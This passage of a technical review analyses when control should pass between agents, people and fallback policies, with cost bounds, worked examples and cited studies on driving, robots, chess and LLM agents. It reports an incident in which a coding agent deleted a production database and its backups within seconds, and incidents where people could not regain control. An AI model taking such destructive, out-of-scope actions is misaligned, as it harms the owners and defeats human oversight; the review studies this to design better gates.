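In the numerical example, an action-comparing gate with $\ell = \ln 0.9$ would divide the steps in the same way, so the actual extra cost would again be 90. But this bound gives about 41,000, when no run can cost more than 1,000. It is so much weaker because it is a worst-case bound that doesn't take into account what the differing actions cost.

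The two gates also differ in what they let the student achieve. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the student tries to overtake a slow vehicle that the cautious teacher would stay behind. A gate that compares actions stops the student every time, while one that compares costs allows the manoeuvre if the estimated cost is low enough. However, the estimate assumes that the teacher takes over one step into the manoeuvre. If the teacher handles a half-finished overtake badly, the gate may block a student that would have completed it safely.

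Xue and colleagues tested their method in simulated driving with teachers at three skill levels, then ran the trained students on 50 unfamiliar roads. With the cost-comparing gate, the students did about equally well whichever teacher they had. Two earlier methods, one of which used an action-comparing gate, did much worse when the teacher was mediocre or poor. The action-comparing method did best on a pendulum task, where each action is a single number and the teacher's choice is usually close to the best one.

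A newer bound has the same weakness as the one for comparing actions. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a teacher takes over a simulated car if the previous step's safety cost was too high, for instance because the car was too close to another vehicle. It then keeps control until the end of the run. If the student gives every action a probability of at least $\delta$, the mixed policy's return differs from the teacher's by at most

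$$\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-\beta)\,R_{\max}\sqrt{-\ln\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. The weighted rate is correct here, because the condition on $\delta$ limits disagreement in every state. But the car has five actions, so $\delta$ can be at most 0.2. With the researchers' $\gamma$ of 0.99, the bound is smaller than the whole range of possible returns only if $\beta$ exceeds 0.994. In other words, more than 99.4% of the disagreement would have to fall on the teacher's steps, while the method deliberately reduces the teacher's role as training goes on.

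Huang and colleagues do not claim that the bound guarantees improvement or safety. The evidence for their method comes from the simulator, where it had a 75% lower crash rate than a standard safe-learning method.

### Always following the cheaper agent

All the bounds so far compare the mixed policy with the teacher. A stronger guarantee is possible if the gate knows both agents' true remaining costs. At every step, the gate chooses the agent that would finish the task at lower cost from the current state if it acted alone. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, proved that this policy is at least as good as the better agent from every state. The proof is short when written in terms of costs.

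Let $F(s)$ be the expected cost of following this rule from state $s$. The claim is that $F(s) \le \min\{V_A(s), V_B(s)\}$.

1. With one step left, the gate picks the agent with the lower cost, so the claim is true.
2. Suppose the claim is true with $n$ steps left, and take a state $s$ with $n+1$ steps left. Call the agent that is cheaper there A.
3. Agent A takes one step at cost $C_A(s)$ and leads to some state $s'$. From there the rule costs $F(s')$, which is at most $V_A(s')$ by assumption.
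4. Hence $F(s) = C_A(s) + \mathbb{E}[F(s')] \le C_A(s) + \mathbb{E}[V_A(s')] = V_A(s)$, which is the lower of the two costs.

The rule can do much better than either agent. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal describe a task in which one agent always goes left, the other always goes right, and each alone earns half of the possible reward. Switching once earns three quarters of the reward, and switching twice earns all of it. But the rule does not always find the best combination, because it scores each agent as if no further handoff would follow.

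The guarantee is consistent with the example of the two matrices, in which switching between good controllers was disastrous, because those controllers took turns without regard to remaining cost. If each step costs $x + y$, with both deviations positive or zero, the total cost is $V_A = 2x + 10y$ under A alone and $V_B = 10x + 2y$ under B alone. A therefore has the lower cost whenever $x$ is larger than $y$. After A acts, $x$ is still larger, so the rule picks one controller at the start and never switches. From $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, it picks B, for a total cost of 2. A alone would have cost 10, and the cost of alternating would have grown without limit.

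The proof also works if each handoff adds a cost $w$, such as the effort of reading a log. The gate then hands over from A to B only if $V_B(s) + w < V_A(s)$. By the same induction, the total cost, including handoffs, is at most the remaining cost of the agent initially in control. If no step has a negative cost, the expected number of handoffs is at most that remaining cost divided by $w$. This margin therefore limits switching without forcing either agent to stay in control for a fixed time.

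When a human takes over, the state must include how ready they are. A driver's remaining cost from a given position on the road is higher if he was reading a moment ago, and the guarantee holds only if $V_B(s)$ reflects that.

### Value estimates in inherited states

In practice, a gate has only estimates of these costs. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that existing policies are often black boxes with unknown value functions. *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (2024) claims that its mixed driving policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as its teacher, but the proof assumes that the switch picks whichever agent's action earns more.

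Estimates from separate training runs may also be on different scales. *Multi-CALF* (2025) therefore divides each policy's estimated improvement by the best value observed for that policy. This makes the figures easier to compare, but the proof above relies on the costs themselves, and the policy with the larger relative improvement may still have the higher cost.

If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true remaining cost, the gate may at every step choose an agent whose cost is up to $2\eta$ higher than the other's. Over $T$ steps, the rule can end up as much as $2\eta T$ worse than the better agent, which is 20 when $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 100$. In the matrix example, a gate with the two estimates swapped would choose the worse controller every time, which leads to the disastrous alternation.

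A margin helps here too. If the gate hands over only when the other agent's estimate is at least $2\eta$ lower, the other agent is at least as good as the current one, so the mixed policy is never worse than the agent that started, however long the run. But the designer has to know $\eta$, and that error bound has to hold in the states where handoffs happen.

Xue and colleagues estimated the teacher's values from 50,000 steps of the teacher's own driving, with random noise added to vary the situations it saw. Their algorithm does not update these estimates once the student starts to drive. The student may then bring the car into a state that the teacher has never been in, and the gate has to predict how well the teacher would cope there, even though such states have the least data.

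In the derivation of the cost-comparing bound, the teacher's steps add nothing to the sum, so handing over to the teacher too often does no harm compared with using the teacher alone. It is dangerous to underestimate the damage from a student's step, for instance because the teacher would do worse from the resulting state than predicted. With Xue and colleagues' threshold of 1.2, a discount factor of 0.99 and the teacher taking 5% of the steps, the guarantee allows a loss of 114 compared with the teacher. If the gate underestimates the damage by 1 on every student step, the permitted loss rises by 95.

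Xue and colleagues recognise that the estimates may fail in unfamiliar states, so they train ten networks on the same data and also let the teacher take over when the networks' estimates differ too much. This improved their results, but networks trained on the same data can produce similar wrong estimates. The teacher may also do badly in the unfamiliar state, and it takes over only after the step that led there.

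A more direct remedy is to collect data from real handoffs. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal do this in their training method, MAMBA. The learner acts until a random step, then a randomly chosen existing policy takes over and finishes the run. The results show how well each policy performs from states it did not choose. More rounds of training average out the random variation in these data, but in their bound a systematic bias in the learning signal remains however long training continues.

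Such trial handoffs are easy to run with coding agents, because their unfinished files can be copied. For a car leaving its lane, they are possible only in a simulator or on a closed track, and the accuracy of the estimates depends on how closely those conditions match real roads and drivers.

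## When a handoff raises total error

A gate that always picks the agent that would add less error over the rest of the task does at least as well as the better agent alone. But it can only let the sender continue or hand over to the receiver. An operator can often restart the task or bring it to a safe stop instead, and either may be better than having an agent finish from a bad state.

### The decision rule

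Suppose the task began in state $s_0$ and the sender has brought it to state $s$. As before, $w$ is the cost of switching and $D$ is the cost of undoing the sender's work. $Z(s)$ is the cost of a safe stop, including the cost of leaving the task unfinished.

| Choice | Expected cost from now on |
|---|---|
| Sender continues | $V_A(s)$ |
| Receiver takes over | $V_B(s) + w$ |
| Receiver restarts the task | $V_B(s_0) + D$ |
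| Safe stop | $Z(s)$ |

A handoff helps if $V_B(s) + w < V_A(s)$. It is the best choice only if $V_B(s) + w$ is also lower than both the cost of restarting and the cost of stopping. The table omits what the sender has already spent because no choice can recover it.

In the ten-step example from the first section, a handoff has a loss of 7 and a restart has a loss of 3 or 9, depending on how much there is to undo. If the operator could stop the task with a loss of 5, stopping would be better than the handoff, and only a restart with nothing to undo would be better than stopping.

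In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a program making a single prediction can pay an expert for an answer, which is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. In a mid-task handoff, the benefit also depends on the state the receiver inherits and how quickly it can start acting well.

### The break-even error rate

The earlier example with 1,000 states assumed that the person errs on 30% of hard states, however he comes to be in them. Taking over mid-course may raise that figure. Let $x$ be his error rate on the 80 hard states that the gate gives him. He also makes 2.25 errors on the 45 easy ones, and the machine makes 25.1 errors on the states it keeps, so the total is

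$$27.35 + 80x.$$

The machine alone makes 58 errors. The shared system makes the same number when $x = 30.65/80$, or about 38.3%. At 42%, it makes about 61 errors, a rate of 6.1% compared with 5.8% for the machine alone.

The break-even point is below the machine's 40% error rate on hard states because the gate also hands over easy states, which the machine handles better than the person does. If the gate handed over only hard states, the person could err on up to 40% of them before handoffs raised total error. With both kinds handed over, the break-even point would fall to 35.5% if taking over also doubled the person's error rate on easy states to 10%.

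Switching costs reduce the margin further. At the original 30%, the 125 handoffs prevent 6.65 errors, so they are worthwhile only if each costs less than about 5% of what an error costs.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured a similar break-even point for language-model agents. During each run, a second model, the critic, predicted whether the run would fail. If failure seemed likely, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning. These interventions were not handoffs, because the same agent stayed in control, but one can count their gains and losses in the same way.

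Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate without interventions, $q$ the share of failing tasks that interventions rescue, and $d$ the share of successful tasks that they spoil. Interventions change the success rate by $pq - (1-p)d$, so they help only if

$$p > \frac{d}{q+d}.$$

The critic predicted failures well, rating a failing case as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. Yet the interventions badly hurt one agent, MiniMax-M2.1. It correctly answered 64% of a set of questions that require several facts on its own, but only 35 to 39% with interventions. The interventions turned about seven successes into failures for every failure they rescued.

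Another agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed so often at simulated household tasks that there were few successes for an intervention to ruin. In a 50-task pilot, $q$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The agent's failure rate was about 89%, above the break-even rate of 82% that these values give. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best type of intervention raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Most of the harm seems to have come from the interruption itself, so better predictions would not have solved the problem. On the questions, Qwen-3-8B scored 57% without interventions, 51% when the critic chose the moments, and 49% when the software intervened equally often at random. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that the three agents would have gained 4 to 8 points if the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result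 would have gained 7 to 11 points. Both estimates assume perfect judgement.

### Handing over too early or too late

Suppose a problem will cause a failure in $n$ steps unless somebody corrects it, and the receiver needs $r$ steps to become effective. If $n \le r$, the receiver can't prevent the failure. The handoff may cause it, because the sender stops working on a problem it might have solved.

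Senders correct many of their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated desktop programs and websites. Without help, the agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, although a few took dozens. An immediate handoff would have interrupted many of these recoveries.

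A simple model combines these considerations. Suppose a gate gives 100 warnings, each ten steps before a possible failure. Without a handoff or a stop, the sender would solve 60 of the problems and the other 40 would end in failure. Every two steps, it would solve half of the 60 that were still unsolved, with the last few solved just in time. A receiver solves 90% of the problems it inherits if it has more than $r$ steps left, and none otherwise. We assign a loss of 100 to a failure, 5 to a handoff and 20 to a safe stop, which works if at least one step remains.

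The table gives the total cost if the operator acts on every problem still unsolved at a given point. Letting the sender continue costs 4,000.

| Steps left | Unsolved problems | Handoff, every receiver needs 5 steps | Handoff, one receiver in five needs 7 steps | Safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 70 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 55 | 825 | 1,815 | 1,100 |
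| 4 | 47.5 | 4,988 | 4,988 | 950 |
| 2 | 43.75 | 4,594 | 4,594 | 875 |

With ten steps left, 60 of the 100 handoffs are unnecessary, and the receiver fails on some problems that the sender would have solved. With six steps left, the sender has already solved 45 of the problems, and handing off leads to fewer failures overall if every receiver needs five steps. With four steps left, the receivers don't have enough time to finish. All the remaining problems fail, including 7.5 that the sender would have solved, so handing off causes more failures than doing nothing.

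The best time to hand over depends on the slowest receivers as well as the average. If one in five needs seven steps to take over, a handoff with six steps left produces a total error of 1,815, more than twice as much as before. The operator should then hand over with eight steps left, which lowers the total error to 1,050. Similarly, if a car allows every driver only the average takeover time, slower drivers won't have enough time to take control.

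A safe stop is the best option in this case, with a total of 875, even though one stop adds four times as much to the total as one handoff. A stop works quickly, so the operator can wait until two steps are left, when nearly all the problems the sender can solve are gone. If each stop added more than 24, the handoff with eight steps left would again have the lower total.

This is why a gate should also consider waiting. With ten steps left, handing over costs much less than letting the sender finish, but handing over two steps later costs less still. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) handles this by comparing a handoff now with a handoff one step later. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues work backwards from the end of the run to find the best agent for each state. With a restart and a stop added, the same approach gives

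$$W(s) = \min\left\{C_A(s) + \mathbb{E}[W(s')],\; V_B(s)+w,\; V_B(s_0)+D,\; Z(s)\right\}.$$

Here $W(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ when the sender is in control, and $s'$ is the state after its next step. The first term is the cost of letting the sender take one more step and then choosing again. The formula assumes that once the receiver takes over, it stays in control.

To use such a rule, a gate must predict which problems the sender will solve. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that reads the task and up to five recent steps when an error occurs. Depending on the agent, it found 59 to 75% of the errors the agent would not correct, and about 70% of the errors it flagged went uncorrected. The researchers did not intervene in any run, so it's unclear whether acting on these predictions would have helped.

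Correcting an error also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. Agents that corrected all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks, compared with 18.0% for those that corrected only some and 20.6% for those that corrected none. The sender's remaining loss therefore depends on the rest of the task as well as the current error.

The evidence is mixed on whether earlier or later handoffs are better. Nearly all the harm that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. But in coding, Ganz and colleagues found that later escalation recovered less. Both findings are plausible, since an early interruption is more likely to be unnecessary and a late one leaves the receiver with more to repair.

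In *Know When to Escalate* (2026), small local models controlled embodied agents, such as robots, and a gate used the current state to determine when a larger cloud model took over. At cloud-use rates of 30 to 50%, the gate achieved success rates of 88.4 to 93.0%, compared with 74.4 to 79.0% for switching at random or at regular intervals. At a cloud-use rate of about 20%, all three methods did about equally well, so better timing helped only when the larger model could act often enough.

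### Learning when to stop

An automatic stop needs a trigger. In *Mo′ States Mo′ Problems* (2019), Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa learned one from recordings of an expert. The recordings need only show the states, not the expert's actions, so a video may be enough. The method has four steps:

1. For each state, estimate the probability that an expert's run visits it.
2. Exclude the rarest states, as long as their probabilities add up to no more than a chosen allowance $\xi$.
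3. Stop the run whenever the learner enters an excluded state.
4. Train the learner under this rule, with no further reward after a stop.

A stricter trigger also stops more runs that would have gone well. Suppose each of $T$ steps gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the estimated probabilities are exact. Then the best policy under the stopping rule gets at most $\xi T$ less total reward than the expert on average, because the expert would enter an excluded state in at most a fraction $\xi$ of runs, and each stop loses at most $T$. With $\xi = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the average loss is at most 1.

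The estimates can be wrong, and the general guarantee is very weak. With 100 possible states, the formula requires about 380 million recorded runs to ensure, with 95% confidence, that estimation errors add no more than 0.01 to $\xi$. But as few as ten recorded runs gave good results on a small grid where the learner's movements were partly random.

These stops took place during training in simulators, where the learner could start again. A car that stops in a busy lane is still in danger. The bound limits the reward lost through unnecessary stops, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner stops early enough or in a safe place.

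The trigger can also miss a stuck agent, because a robot that never leaves its starting point remains in a state the expert has visited. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest giving each time step its own set of allowed states, or stopping an agent that visits a state more often than the expert did.

Stopping an agent can do more harm at one step than at the next. If it stops after paying an invoice but before sending the receipt, it leaves a problem behind. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the question of whether an interrupted agent should abort at once, finish its current step or roll back what it has done. In the invoice case, it may be best to let the agent send the receipt and then stop.

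### Repeated handoffs

A receiver that has solved the immediate problem can hand control back. The same rule then applies with the roles reversed, and the original sender inherits a state the receiver produced. Each handoff adds another switching cost and another chance of a bad start. If 20% of handoffs led to unfamiliar states, as in the earlier 100-step example, three independent handoffs would have a 49% chance of leading to at least one such state. Rapid switching can also make a run unstable even when each controller would be stable alone.

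In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a large language model takes over when a faster agent starts repeating itself. The large model chooses two actions, then returns control without testing whether the faster agent can now make progress. If the faster agent starts repeating itself again, the large model takes over again.

Whether such short takeovers cost less than a permanent handoff depends on how often the trouble returns. Suppose each switch costs 5 and the trouble returns after a takeover with probability $\rho$. The expected number of takeovers is $1/(1-\rho)$. Each requires two switches, so the expected switching cost is $10/(1-\rho)$, which is 20 for $\rho = 0.5$ and 50 for $\rho = 0.8$. If letting the larger model finish the task costs an extra 30, a permanent handoff costs 35 including its single switch. If we ignore the cost of the larger model's few actions during short takeovers,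 they are cheaper than a permanent handoff at $\rho = 0.5$ but more expensive at $\rho = 0.8$.

### Using a partial run to decide on a restart

Restarting takes little extra work when the sender's work is easy to discard and the receiver can do the whole task quickly. For the Claude pair in Ganz and colleagues' coding tests, restarting was better than a handoff with the full log. A restart doesn't have to waste everything the sender did, because the partial run can show whether a restart is needed.

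*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets a cheap model begin a coding task and work for up to four turns. Another model then reads the log and estimates how likely the cheap model is to succeed. If the estimate is high enough, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, a stronger model starts again from the original task. The researchers chose a restart over a handoff partly because strong models tend to repeat a weaker model's mistakes after reading its reasoning.

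Let $p_A$ be the cheap model's estimated chance of success and $c_A$ the cost of the rest of its run. For the stronger model, $p_B$ and $c_B$ refer to a complete new run. The cheap model should continue if

$$p_A - \lambda c_A \ge p_B - \lambda c_B,$$

where $\lambda$ converts money into chances of success. In one test, GPT-5 mini solved 55.6% of the tasks at about 3 cents each, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% at about 78 cents. If a solved task is worth five dollars, $\lambda$ is 0.2 per dollar, and GPT-5 mini should continue when its estimated chance is above about 55%. If a solved task is worth fifty dollars, that threshold rises to about 69%.

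Son and colleagues prove that an ideal gate that reads the partial run does at least as well as one that reads only the task description, because it can ignore the extra information. But the theorem does not account for the cheap model's first few turns, which starting with the stronger model would avoid. A learned gate may also use the extra information badly.

The test results are mixed. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model, the gate's cost-efficiency score rose from 0.63 with the task description alone to 0.78 after two turns. A score of 1 means the stronger model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. The test had only 100 tasks, so chance may explain some of the increase. The gate also got no better at predicting success, rating a solved task above an unsolved one about 60% of the time, compared with 62% before the first turn. On another set of tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the cheap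 model, reading the partial run lowered the cost-efficiency score from 0.63 to between 0.48 and 0.55.

*Scrouting* (2026) points out that a restart of this kind also discards what the cheap model has found. It mentions CodeRescue, a system that chooses between reflection, a new plan and escalation during the run. Reflection or a new plan could be worth trying when the sender has found the right files but misunderstood the bug.

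Restarting a task cannot undo some actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, describes a Cursor coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment, but its access key allowed far more than the job needed. Few people could understand the situation and step in within nine seconds, so a gate would have had to come before the deletion, such as a requirement that a person approve it.

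The study counts 42 incidents in which someone recognised a problem but an attempt to stop, override or hand over didn't restore human control. In another 54, people regained control only after an important action had begun or finished, which left little or no time to intervene. These are collected incidents, so the numbers don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

### What an operator needs to measure

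To apply the rule, an operator needs to know how often the receiver errs when it starts from the states it inherits, not just on ordinary runs. In the 1,000-state example, suppose the person's true error rate after taking over in a hard state is 30%. The operator would need about 120 such takeovers for a 95% confidence interval to exclude the break-even rate of 38.3%. At 80 hard handoffs per 1,000 states, the operator would have to observe about 1,500 states.

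The operator also needs to know how the sender would have done if it had continued. This is usually unknown because the handoff stops the sender, but an operator who can copy the work can let both agents finish. Otherwise, if a failure would do little harm, the operator could choose some warnings at random and let the sender continue after them.

Measuring the effort of a restart means counting both a complete new run and the work of undoing the old one. Undoing changes to files in a repository takes almost no work. If an agent has sent messages or moved money, the operator may not know how much work is involved until somebody tries to reverse those actions.

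A small pilot can give a first estimate, but some of its figures will be based on very few cases. In the household pilot of Vasudev and colleagues, the agent succeeded on about one task in ten, or about five in each pass through the 50 tasks, so the estimate that interventions spoil 56% of successes comes from few runs. Measuring rare failures takes far more data. If one handoff in 10,000 ends in a crash, an operator would need roughly 40,000 handoffs to rule out a rate twice as high.

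## Preparing the sender and the receiver

If handoffs raise total error, an operator can also change how the agents behave. The sender can learn to leave the task in states the receiver can handle well, and the receiver can practise in states like those it will inherit. Engineers can make the transfer less abrupt, and sometimes an agent can return the task to a familiar state before the receiver continues.

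### A strong engine that plays for its weak partner

In the coin-toss chess games of Hamade and colleagues, the engine that scored 66.5% against Leela's team plays with its weak partner, Maia, in mind. It chooses its moves by looking ahead:

1. It picks five strong candidate moves.
2. For each one, it simulates the opponents' reply and its own team's next move.
3. It repeats this for all four ways the two coin tosses could fall.
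4. It plays the candidate with the highest average chance of winning.

In effect, the engine takes account of its partner's remaining cost, $V_B(s)$, while Leela chooses as though it would make every later move itself.

As a result, the sender makes slightly worse moves. Hamade and colleagues measured how many percentage points of winning chance each player lost per move. The look-ahead engine lost 1.37 points, compared with 1.16 for Leela, but the engine's partner lost 3.37, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

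Some of this gap between the partners comes from the look-ahead engine tricking its opponents. The opposing weak player lost 1.38 points more when it moved directly after the engine than when it moved after the engine's partner. The engine also reduced the loss on its own partner's next move, by 1.88 points if Leela had moved in between and by 0.61 points if Leela's partner had. Hamade and colleagues believe that when Leela's partner was next to move, the engine often preferred to set a trap for it.

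They also built a version that only tricks, which scored 62.5%, and one that only helps, which scored 57.0%. A coding agent or a driving system has no opponent to trick, so 57.0% is probably the better guide to what a sender can gain by considering its receiver.

Two other engines also beat Leela's team. One, a version of Leela trained further on 10,000 games between mixed teams, scored 55.0%. The other, which searched only moves that Maia would consider, scored 56.5%, even though it scored just 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess. Being weak is not enough to win, though, since a team of two Maias scored 7.5%.

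Preparing for the wrong partner can be worse than not preparing at all. The look-ahead engine designed for Maia scored only 44.0% when the weak players were instead a version of Stockfish, a different engine, reduced to about Maia's strength. With models of 23 individual human players, it used the generic Maia closest to each player's rating and had a median score of 53.3%. A rough model of the receiver can therefore be good enough if it captures the receiver's style as well as its strength.

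The look-ahead engine needs a model of each of the other players and has to run several engines for every move. All the players in these experiments were programs, so it is still unknown how much a human partner would benefit.

### Ending one skill where the next can begin

Robots often perform a long task as a series of separate skills, such as reaching, grasping and inserting. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999) arranged such skills so that each one ends in a state from which the next one works.

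Suppose a task requires five skills in sequence, each of which succeeds 95% of the time from a suitable starting state. If every skill ends in a suitable state for the next, the whole task succeeds in $0.95^5$, or 77%, of runs. If 20% of the end states are unsuitable and the next skill always fails from them, only 32% of runs succeed. Improving each skill's success rate from suitable states to 99% would raise that figure only to 39%.

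A designer can train the next skill to accept more starting states or train the earlier skill to end in fewer. A skill that starts in more varied states may also end in more varied ones, which can cause problems for later skills. Lee and colleagues (2021) therefore also limited the states in which learned skills end. Doing this requires knowing which states the next skill can start from, and the earlier skill may have to take extra steps to reach one.

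Aviation has a similar rule. Under the manual from the Flight 006 case, pilots centre the control wheel before switching off the autopilot, so the aircraft they take over no longer depends on the autopilot's correction. The rule shows that people use this remedy outside the laboratory, but not how many accidents the remedy prevents.

### Learning from the receiver's own mistakes

DAgger, the training method that kept the racing-game car on the track, works in rounds. Ross and colleagues describe the following loop:

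1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The current policy performs the task. In some versions, a biased coin gives the expert some of the steps.
3. For every state in these runs, the expert names the action he would have taken.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the developer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

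The video game *Super Mario Bros.* shows why the second and third steps matter. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A policy trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because no recording showed what to do there. With DAgger, the policy got stuck during training, received the right action for that state and learned to get free. Its average distance rose to about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 units long. Training on more recordings of the expert alone did not produce a similar improvement.

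Letting the expert take some of the steps after the first round helped slightly. The average distance was 3,030 when the expert's share of the steps halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first. Ross and colleagues suggest that an expert who frees a stuck policy lets it reach a wider variety of states. But learning was much slower when the expert's share fell by only a tenth per round.

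The guarantee has the same form as the recoverability bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states collected in all the rounds. With enough data, and a suitable training objective, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ produces at least one policy with

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + \text{constant}.$$

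DAgger thus reduces the error rate in the states that the learner reaches. It leaves $u$ unchanged, so the learner still cannot recover from a state that even the expert could not recover from. And if no policy of the chosen type can handle all the collected states, $\varepsilon$ stays high.

A receiver trained in this way has practised recovering from its own mistakes, but another agent's mistakes may be different. To prepare it for a particular sender, a developer would let the sender act first and have the expert supply corrections from the handoff onward. The main demand is on the expert's time. A planning program can label thousands of states with the action it would take, but people find it hard to give steering corrections for a car they aren't controlling.

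### Letting a person decide when to take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues) addresses this difficulty by giving the person real control. The learning policy drives until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over, steers back to a safe part of the road and returns control. The policy is trained only on the original demonstrations and the person's steering and speed commands during these corrections.

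In ordinary DAgger, the person either gets no response from the car or shares control with the policy from moment to moment. Both arrangements can make the steering seem delayed and change how the person drives. In the simulated tests, policies trained with DAgger became less reliable in the later rounds, when the person had only a small share of control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the person's commands had become worse, but they did not test this.

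Kelly and colleagues also tested the methods in a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started from the same 10,000 demonstrated actions and then had five more rounds of training. On five test layouts, the policy trained by behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. They say these numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

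The method relies on a person noticing danger and reacting in time, and the paper acknowledges that this makes it unsuitable for some tasks. The Autopilot crashes show how badly people can do this job. Each correction also begins with a takeover, so it may start with the overshoot that drivers show before their steering settles, and the policy would then learn to imitate the overshoot as well.

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with a robot arm that scoops rice from one bowl into another. The operator pressed a button on a hand-held controller to take over, for example when the arm was about to spill, and released it once the task was going well. The recordings also included the camera images from just before the takeover, so the policy could learn to recognize when something was about to go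 wrong.

| Training data | Total recorded time | Rice moved in 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 full demonstrations | 272 s | 4.0 g |
| 40 full demonstrations | 574 s | 19.8 g |
| 20 full demonstrations, 20 takeovers | 378 s | 35.4 g |
| 60 full demonstrations | 869 s | 41.0 g |
| 20 full demonstrations, 40 takeovers | 466 s | 49.2 g |

A takeover lasted about 5 seconds on average, compared with about 14 for a full demonstration. In the 40-recording comparison, takeovers were clearly more useful than the same number of extra demonstrations. In the 60-recording comparison, the difference of 8.2 grams could be due to chance, since each policy had only ten trials. The recorded time leaves out the time the operator spent watching the arm for failures. If the policy rarely fails, the operator will spend most of the time waiting.

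### Practice at finishing computer tasks

The takeovers in these two studies taught the policy to avoid or repair its own bad states. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) makes the handoff itself part of the training. GUI agents operate ordinary desktop programs and websites by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The training method has four steps:

1. The agent attempts each task several times. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the successes and failures and writes short hints about what to do, what to avoid and how to check the result.
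2. The agent begins the task again without hints and takes between 1 and 20 steps.
3. The same agent then gets the hints and tries to finish from there. A program checks the final result, and a language model rejects runs that succeeded by accident or behaved badly.
4. The agent learns from the steps after the handoff, without the hints, together with expert runs and its own successes. The steps before the handoff provide context, but the agent does not learn to imitate them.

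After several rounds, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 55.1% of the tasks in a standard test of desktop skills, up from 32.7%. A model in the same family with 30 billion parameters rose from 31.9% to 58.4%. Both models also learned from expert runs, so practice at continuing half-finished tasks explains only part of these gains.

The researchers then tested handoffs directly on 142 tasks that the original 8-billion-parameter agent had failed. That agent took the first $k$ steps, and another agent finished without hints. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

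| Steps before the handoff | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Trained 30B | Trained 8B | Untrained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3 | 62.0 | 59.2 | 42.3 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 71.8 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 37.3 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.9 | 51.4 | 42.3 | 16.9 |
| 15 | 47.2 | 51.4 | 47.2 | 35.2 | 23.9 |
| 20 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 42.3 | 37.3 | 26.1 |
| Average of all 20 depths | 63.3 | 56.3 | 50.3 | 39.2 | 18.9 |

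Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the best receiver at the earliest handoff, but it lost 33 points as the handoff came later. The researchers attribute this loss to the mistakes that build up in the weak agent's opening. A later handoff also leaves fewer steps for finishing the task, so the table does not show how much of the loss the mistakes caused.

Their trained 30-billion-parameter agent, which they also describe as robust across handoff depths, lost 17 points between the first depth and the last. It was more robust than Sonnet but lost slightly more than Kimi K2.5, which lost 14 points without this training. The trained 8-billion-parameter agent lost only 5.

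The untrained agent did better after longer openings. The researchers suggest that a long opening at least gets a weak agent to the right program or menu, which it might not have found on its own. For such a receiver, the inherited-state penalty may even be negative.

Comparing the trained agent with another agent gives better evidence that the practice improved its ability to take over. GUI-Owl-1.5, which also has 8 billion parameters, scored 52.4% on the general test, close to the trained agent's 55.1%. But it solved only 28.2% of the handed-over tasks, compared with 39.2% for the trained agent. The two agents differ in other ways, so the training method may not account for the whole gap.

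Practice at several depths also worked better than practice at one. In the first round, training on handoffs after 1 to 20 steps gave a score of 45.7%, compared with 41.0% to 43.2% for narrower ranges. The full range also supplied more examples, and their number may have helped as much as their variety.

This training makes it easier for the receiver to finish from the states the sender leaves, but it doesn't change those states. Its main drawback is the computer time it takes, because the agent has to repeat the opening of a task for each practice handoff. It also needs a program that can check whether the task succeeded. The method keeps only tasks that the agent can finish with hints, so the training data leaves out the hardest inherited states. Researchers have so far tested it only on benchmark tasks, not on people's everyday computer work.

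### A smooth transfer of control

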